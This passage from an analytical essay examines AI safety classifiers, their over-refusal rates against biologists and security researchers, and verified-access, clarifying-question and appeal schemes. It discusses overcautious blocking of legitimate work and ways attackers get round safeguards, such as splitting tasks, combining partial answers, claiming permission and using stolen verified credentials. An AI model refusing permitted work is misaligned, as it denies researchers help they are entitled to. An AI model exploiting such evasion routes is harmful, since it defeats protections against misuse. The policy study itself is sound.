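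Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. In early tests on Anthropic's own products, it blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If other classifiers rarely fired, these figures imply that about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were in cybersecurity. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) directs organizations that do such work to apply for access to Mythos.

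Chaining the published percentages together gives a rough picture of the whole period, with the number of blocks at launch set to 100:

| Date | Biology blocks | Cybersecurity blocks |
|---|---|---|
| June 9, launch | 100 | 100 |
| July 1, new cybersecurity classifier | 100 | Probably more than 100 |
| August 7, new biology classifier | 15 | No new figure |
| September 1, Fable 5.1 | 15 | 40 |
| November 9, Fable 5.2 | 9 | 16 |

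This assumes that users' requests stayed much the same and that Anthropic measured September's reduction relative to the launch version. The percentages also come from different tests, so the last row could easily be off by several percentage points.

Even so, Anthropic seems to have removed about nine-tenths of the biology blocks and more than four-fifths of the cybersecurity blocks within five months. It also says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. A critic could reasonably conclude that most of the blocks at launch had prevented nothing.

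That may be true, but Anthropic might still have needed them in June, when it didn't yet have the more accurate classifiers. Robustness, which is how well a classifier resists people who try to defeat it, is also only part of protection. A classifier could be as hard to defeat as its predecessor and still let through more of the harmful requests from people who simply ask.

### Sessions, departures and attackers

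At launch, the only overall figure Anthropic gave was that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This counts every fallback, whether the user asked for ransomware or for help with biology homework. Wrongful fallbacks must therefore have occurred in less than 5% of sessions, but the figure doesn't show how much less.

The figure is also an average over all users, so it doesn't show the rate for biologists, most of whose questions would have triggered a fallback at launch.

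A fallback rate can improve because researchers leave. Suppose 50 of 1,000 sessions include a fallback, and the users behind 40 of those sessions switch to another company. Then 10 of the remaining 960 sessions include a fallback, so the rate drops from 5% to about 1% without any change to the classifier.

Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. That's one founder's impression of his customers. Anthropic hasn't published how many researchers left after a fallback, or how many kept using Claude but abandoned the work it had refused.

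The company could probably estimate the first number. It keeps all Fable traffic for 30 days, partly to help it reduce false positives, so it could check how many users return in the weeks after a fallback. The August change provides a comparison, because it helped students but not virologists. Suppose the share of students who returned within a month of a fallback rose from 40% to 55% after August 7, while the same share among virologists rose from 40% to 45%. The new classifier would then account for about ten points of the students' increase, provided the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

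Anthropic also hasn't published how many attackers each setting stopped, which is harder to estimate. The company could run the same sample of stored requests through the June and August classifiers, then ask biologists to review the ones that only the June version blocked. This would show how many dangerous requests the looser setting now lets through, one of the numbers needed to judge whether tightening prevents more harm than it causes. But the reviewers couldn't tell how many of the people who made those requests would have found the same help elsewhere, and the sample would leave out anyone who expected a refusal and never asked.

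## Verified access for researchers

Under verified access, a provider checks who users are and what they work on, then relaxes its safeguards for those who pass. For example, biologists and penetration testers whose requests Fable 5.2 refuses can apply to use Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards. Verified access is the main proposal for sparing compliant researchers from strict refusals, because it lets the provider treat users differently even when they send the same text.

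### Why a credential counts for more than an explanation

Attackers can easily invent a purpose, so Wybitul proposes relying on credentials instead of stated purposes. Credentials such as identity checks, institutional affiliations or government certificates are harder to fake because someone other than the user vouches for them. Under his proposal, experts help the provider sort sensitive knowledge into categories, and the provider decides which credential each category requires. In his example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require an identity check, and the antibody question requires a biosafety certificate.

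As the model writes an answer, a classifier assigns it to a category, and the system checks whether the user has permission for that category. If the user doesn't and the classifier is confident, the system refuses and shows which check the user would have to pass to get the answer. If the classifier is unsure, the system can let the model finish, keep a more detailed log and review the answer before the user sees it.

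The categories have to be narrow, because "work with dangerous pathogens" would cover many harmless questions. Wybitul would divide such work into parts, such as obtaining a pathogen, growing it and running the equipment, and have experts judge how often each part serves harmless purposes. He points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention already lists precursor chemicals as well as the weapons made from them, so experts can sometimes make such divisions.

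Wybitul's strongest claim is that verification can reduce over-refusals without making any legitimate user worse off. If a provider asks for credentials only where it would otherwise refuse, a researcher who ignores the offer loses nothing, and one who accepts it gets an answer. This holds as long as the refusal threshold stays the same for everyone else. But his design also asks for credentials before some answers that models now give to anyone, to stop attackers from splitting up their tasks. People who can't get a credential would lose those answers.

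Verification also gives a provider a reason to tighten the public threshold. Suppose that 10,000 researchers and ten attackers ask about a guarded subject, and that 7,000 of the researchers and one attacker pass the check. Before verification, there were 1,000 researchers for each attacker. The unverified group has 3,000 researchers and nine attackers, or about 333 to one. A stricter threshold for this group would therefore affect about a third as many researchers for each attacker, although nobody in the group has changed what they ask. Verification may thus increase the burden on researchers without a credential, even as it reduces the burden on those who have one.

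### The security programs

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with an automated identity check, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In April it added higher tiers for people willing to prove that they defend computer systems. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders*, reports that the company was expanding the program from a limited group to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Users in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had trained for defensive work and given fewer restrictions.

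OpenAI may ask applicants about their organization, the defensive work they want help with and the workspace they will use. Members may work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and they may not resell access or build it into a product for customers. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute so they could test its abilities and safeguards.

Anthropic's program had a single level of access until October 6, 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the three tiers that replaced it:

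| Tier | Who can apply | Work it unlocks | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Individuals and organizations with a paid plan | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Two days |
| Red Team | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development | Two weeks, but demand is causing delays |
| Specialized | Organizations, for up to 25 users | Authorized attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | None |

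Anthropic asks for more proof at higher tiers. Individuals show a government photo ID, may have to take a selfie, and describe their work. An established testing firm can qualify for the Red Team tier with one public credential, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw. A small firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognized certificates, public information about its services, and evidence of recent work for a client. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the Specialized tier.

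No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data or any request with a stated malicious purpose. The program doesn't loosen the biology safeguards, and Anthropic warns approved users that its classifiers may still block some of the work their tier allows.

The Defense tier covers the kind of work Hugging Face's staff needed help with in July. But two days is a long wait during a break-in, and the staff finished their analysis in hours with an open-weight model. A security team therefore benefits mainly if it applies before it needs the access. Even then, on most of Anthropic's business products, approval has no effect until an administrator assigns the access to the right people, a step that is easy to overlook until an emergency.

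### The biology programs

Biologists have fewer options. OpenAI offers less restricted models to select institutions that have a service agreement with it, after considering their biosafety, security and planned work. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. To grant trusted access for biology research, OpenAI requires a verifiable identity, an organizational affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission.

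Anthropic's counterpart is the Life Sciences Verification Program. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the program gives professionals a Mythos model with safeguards designed for research and development, and all other safeguards stay in place. By late August 2026, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government. Life scientists could apply by the time Mythos 5.2 was released in November.

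Anthropic's own tests give some idea of what these researchers gain. An early step in developing many drugs is designing a molecule that binds to a chosen target in the body. Typically, 10% to 15% of designed proteins work. Outside laboratories tested Mythos 5.1's designs for 12 targets, and nearly half worked. Fable 5.1 passes requests for this kind of work to a weaker Opus model.

Much of the benefit of verified access may come from the looser safeguards rather than the stronger model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on a 24-hour protein-design test, and Opus 5.5 without its safeguards scored 82.6%. A biologist switched from Mythos 5.2 to Opus 5.5 would lose little on that task if Opus 5.5 answered freely. But Opus 5.5 does not answer freely and, for example, refused Constantinides and Quick's saponin question.

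Scientists outside the restricted fields would gain almost nothing by applying. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the difference to Fable's safeguards.

### Researchers who don't fit the requirements

Access requirements can exclude researchers who should qualify, as the case of the researcher who designed part of a Lassa fever vaccine with DeepSeek's help shows. The researcher has a laboratory and was answering a call from the Nigerian government, so they might have been able to pass an identity check or answer a question about institutional purpose.

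The designer of the Lassa vaccine chose parts of the virus on a computer and then displayed them on phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Somebody who works this way may never need to handle Lassa virus, and so may have no certificate for handling dangerous pathogens. Wybitul's highest category, which requires such a certificate, would then exclude a vaccine designer for using a safer method.

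Nationality can also matter more than credentials. At its launch in September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organizations, and Anthropic was working with the US government to extend access to partners elsewhere. A Nigerian laboratory would have had to wait for a decision involving the US government, although Lassa fever is a much more urgent problem in Nigeria than in the United States. Wybitul recognizes that some certificates don't exist everywhere and suggests that providers work with regional authorities and approve people manually in the meantime.

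Independent researchers have a better chance of getting access in security than in biology. Anthropic's Defense tier is open to bug bounty hunters, who earn money by reporting flaws, and to volunteers who maintain open-source software. But an individual can't apply for the Red Team tier, so someone who tests networks alone can't get the help that a firm can. OpenAI gives biology access only to researchers affiliated with an organization.

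Students might get access through a supervisor. Anthropic already handles some discounted subscriptions in a similar way. A principal investigator, the scientist who leads a laboratory, gets verified and then adds the laboratory's other researchers. A provider could use the same process to relax safeguards for students and hold the supervisor responsible for how they used the model. A student whose supervisor was unhelpful would still lack access.

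Vetting takes time even for researchers who qualify. The identity check takes under five minutes, according to instructions reproduced in the forum post *Claude may require identity verification in some cases*, but gathering evidence about an organization takes longer. An application that took three hours at $60 an hour would cost $180, about as much as ten wrongful refusals at the $18.50 average from the earlier invented example. A virologist who meets 20 refusals a year would recover that cost in about six months, while a doctor who meets two would need almost five years and would probably never apply.

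The loss of privacy is harder to estimate. Verification links a person's name to their questions, and a researcher's questions can reveal an unpublished vaccine design or a flaw that nobody has fixed yet. Anthropic requires everyone in its security program to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse, unless their organization has an exemption. Wybitul names surveillance and leaks as risks of his proposal and recommends privacy-preserving auditing tools. Anthropic is developing a system that would keep eligible organizations' data on infrastructure those organizations control, which would reduce the risk for large companies first.

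### Attackers with real credentials

Credential checks stop people without credentials, including most novices, but a state team can have real ones. Anthropic cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. The people who hid the purpose of their biology work from Anthropic were working scientists, and some of their institutions could have supplied any documents an AI provider asked for.

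OpenAI's requirement that the research fit the institution's mission doesn't exclude institutions whose mission is itself dangerous. A military institute that studies how viruses spread could accurately describe a project on that subject and meet the requirement. The provider therefore also has to judge the institution itself. Involving the US government may help, because it knows more about foreign weapons programs than a company does, but this is also likely to exclude honest scientists from countries the government distrusts.

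Whether verification is worthwhile despite admitting one such team depends on how likely the team was to find equivalent help elsewhere. If each of the 7,000 verified researchers would otherwise meet 20 wrongful refusals a year, at $18.50 each, verification saves them about $2.6 million a year. Suppose the one attacker who passed the check with them is a specialist, and that a model's help adds $50 million in expected harm if the specialist has no equivalent source. If a refused specialist has a 98% chance of finding equivalent help, admitting this one adds $1 million in expected harm, which is less than the researchers save. If the chance is 90%, it adds $5 million, and verification does more harm than good. The benefit and harm are equal at a bypass rate of about 95%.

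Verified access is therefore safest for help that a capable attacker could get from another model, and riskiest for abilities that only the newest closed models have. Researchers also have the most reason to apply for those abilities. A provider can offset some of this risk because it knows who its verified users are and can investigate them, whereas an attacker who uses an open-weight model may leave no record with anyone.

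Real credentials can also end up with the wrong people. A verified account would be worth more than an ordinary one to a business like the unauthorized reseller in the smallpox-family case. Both companies prohibit members from passing on their access without approval. Anthropic also caps the number of users in its upper two tiers. If an organization exceeds the cap, all its workspaces lose that access, so administrators have a strong reason to track the number of users.

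Credential theft is a realistic danger because anyone holding a stolen token from a verified account could ask for whatever that account's tier allows. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a worm that searched infected machines for login tokens and targeted Claude Code. Anthropic requires organizations in the Defense tier to replace the keys their software uses at least every seven days, so a thief would lose access within a week unless they also stole the next key. From December 15, 2026, that tier will require login methods that resist phishing and will no longer accept long-lived keys. Anthropic has also hired outside firms to watch black markets for leaked credentials.

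Most of these protections depend on the customer. Applicants for the Red Team tier have to attest that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use, but an organization could lie about this or be mistaken about its own security.

### Clarifying questions

Providers could also try easier measures that don't require users to submit documents. The simplest is for the model to ask a question before it refuses. If it asks about the user's purpose, an attacker can lie, which is the problem verification was meant to solve.

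Questions about the task are more useful than questions about the user because they don't rely on what users say about themselves. A model that receives a vague request to "test this exploit" could ask whether the user needs to attack a system or only to confirm that an update has fixed the flaw. An administrator who only needs to confirm the fix can then get an answer that contains no working attack. Someone who wants the attack can give the same reply, but gets only the same harmless answer.

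A question also prompts the user to try again, which helps people who would otherwise give up. In the earlier calculation, a researcher made two tries and an attacker made 50. If the system refuses each try with probability *p*, one more try raises the researcher's chance of success by *p*²(1 − *p*) and the attacker's by *p*<sup>50</sup>(1 − *p*). The researcher's gain is larger for any *p* between 0 and 1. At a refusal probability of 0.9, the researcher's chance rises from 19% to 27%, while the attacker's stays at about 99.5%.

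The advantage can disappear if the question reveals what an attacker should say. If a model asks "Do you have permission to test this network?", the attacker can claim permission in every remaining attempt. Questions about the task reveal less, provided the answers can only narrow what the model will do and never unlock anything more dangerous. Automated agents may also have nobody available to answer, so a question could stop their work just as a refusal would.

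### Partial answers

OpenAI's safe-completion training encourages partial answers that leave out operational detail. Such an answer can be enough for a student who wants to know how a toxin affects the body, or for a manager who wants to know whether a newly reported flaw affects the company.

Attackers generally gain less, because they wanted the missing details and general explanations are easy to find. A complete novice might still learn what to look up next. If the model gives different details in answer to different questions, someone can also combine them, as Glukhov and colleagues showed. A provider therefore has to keep the same details out of the answers to all the related questions, which is harder than keeping them out of one.

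Verification can help specialists who need more detail than models give the public by default. OpenAI's special access program allows its models to give vetted institutions more detailed answers in dual-use areas.

The model should also make clear that it has left something out. Otherwise a partial answer would have the same drawback as Fable 5's hidden restriction in June. The notice also informs attackers, but they would probably have spotted the missing steps anyway.

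### Appeals after a refusal

Anthropic has something close to an appeal for security work. Users who believe Claude has blocked a legitimate task can apply for adjusted safeguards through Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* form. When Claude Code refused to analyze the worm for AppSec Santa's writer, the refusal included a link to the Cyber Verification Program, much as Wybitul recommends. But both routes lead to an application for future access rather than a review of the refusal itself, and an applicant whom Anthropic turns down must wait seven days to reapply.

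In a real appeal, a person would review the refused request and decide whether the system was wrong. This favors honest users more clearly than a question or a partial answer does, because a researcher can supply evidence and has little to fear from scrutiny. An attacker who appeals draws attention to a request that might otherwise have gone unnoticed among thousands of refusals. The provider should still limit what its decisions reveal, or attackers could use appeals to learn where the threshold for refusal lies.

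Few people will bother to apply for verified access. Most refused users in Kireyev's chat logs didn't send another message, and filling in a form takes more effort than that. Researchers with a deadline have more at stake than those users did, but they also have less time to wait for a decision.

Even a small number of appeals could be useful if the provider treats them as reports of faults in the filter. In the earlier invented example, a stricter filter wrongly refused a million requests a year at a cost of $18.5 million. If researchers appealed 1% of these refusals and each review took 15 minutes at $60 an hour, the reviews would cost $150,000. If the reviewers found that one kind of harmless question caused a fifth of the refusals, and the provider retrained the filter to allow it, researchers, including those who never appealed, would save up to $3.7 million a year. Because appeals come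 from people who know about the form and have time to complete it, the provider would also need to check a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed.
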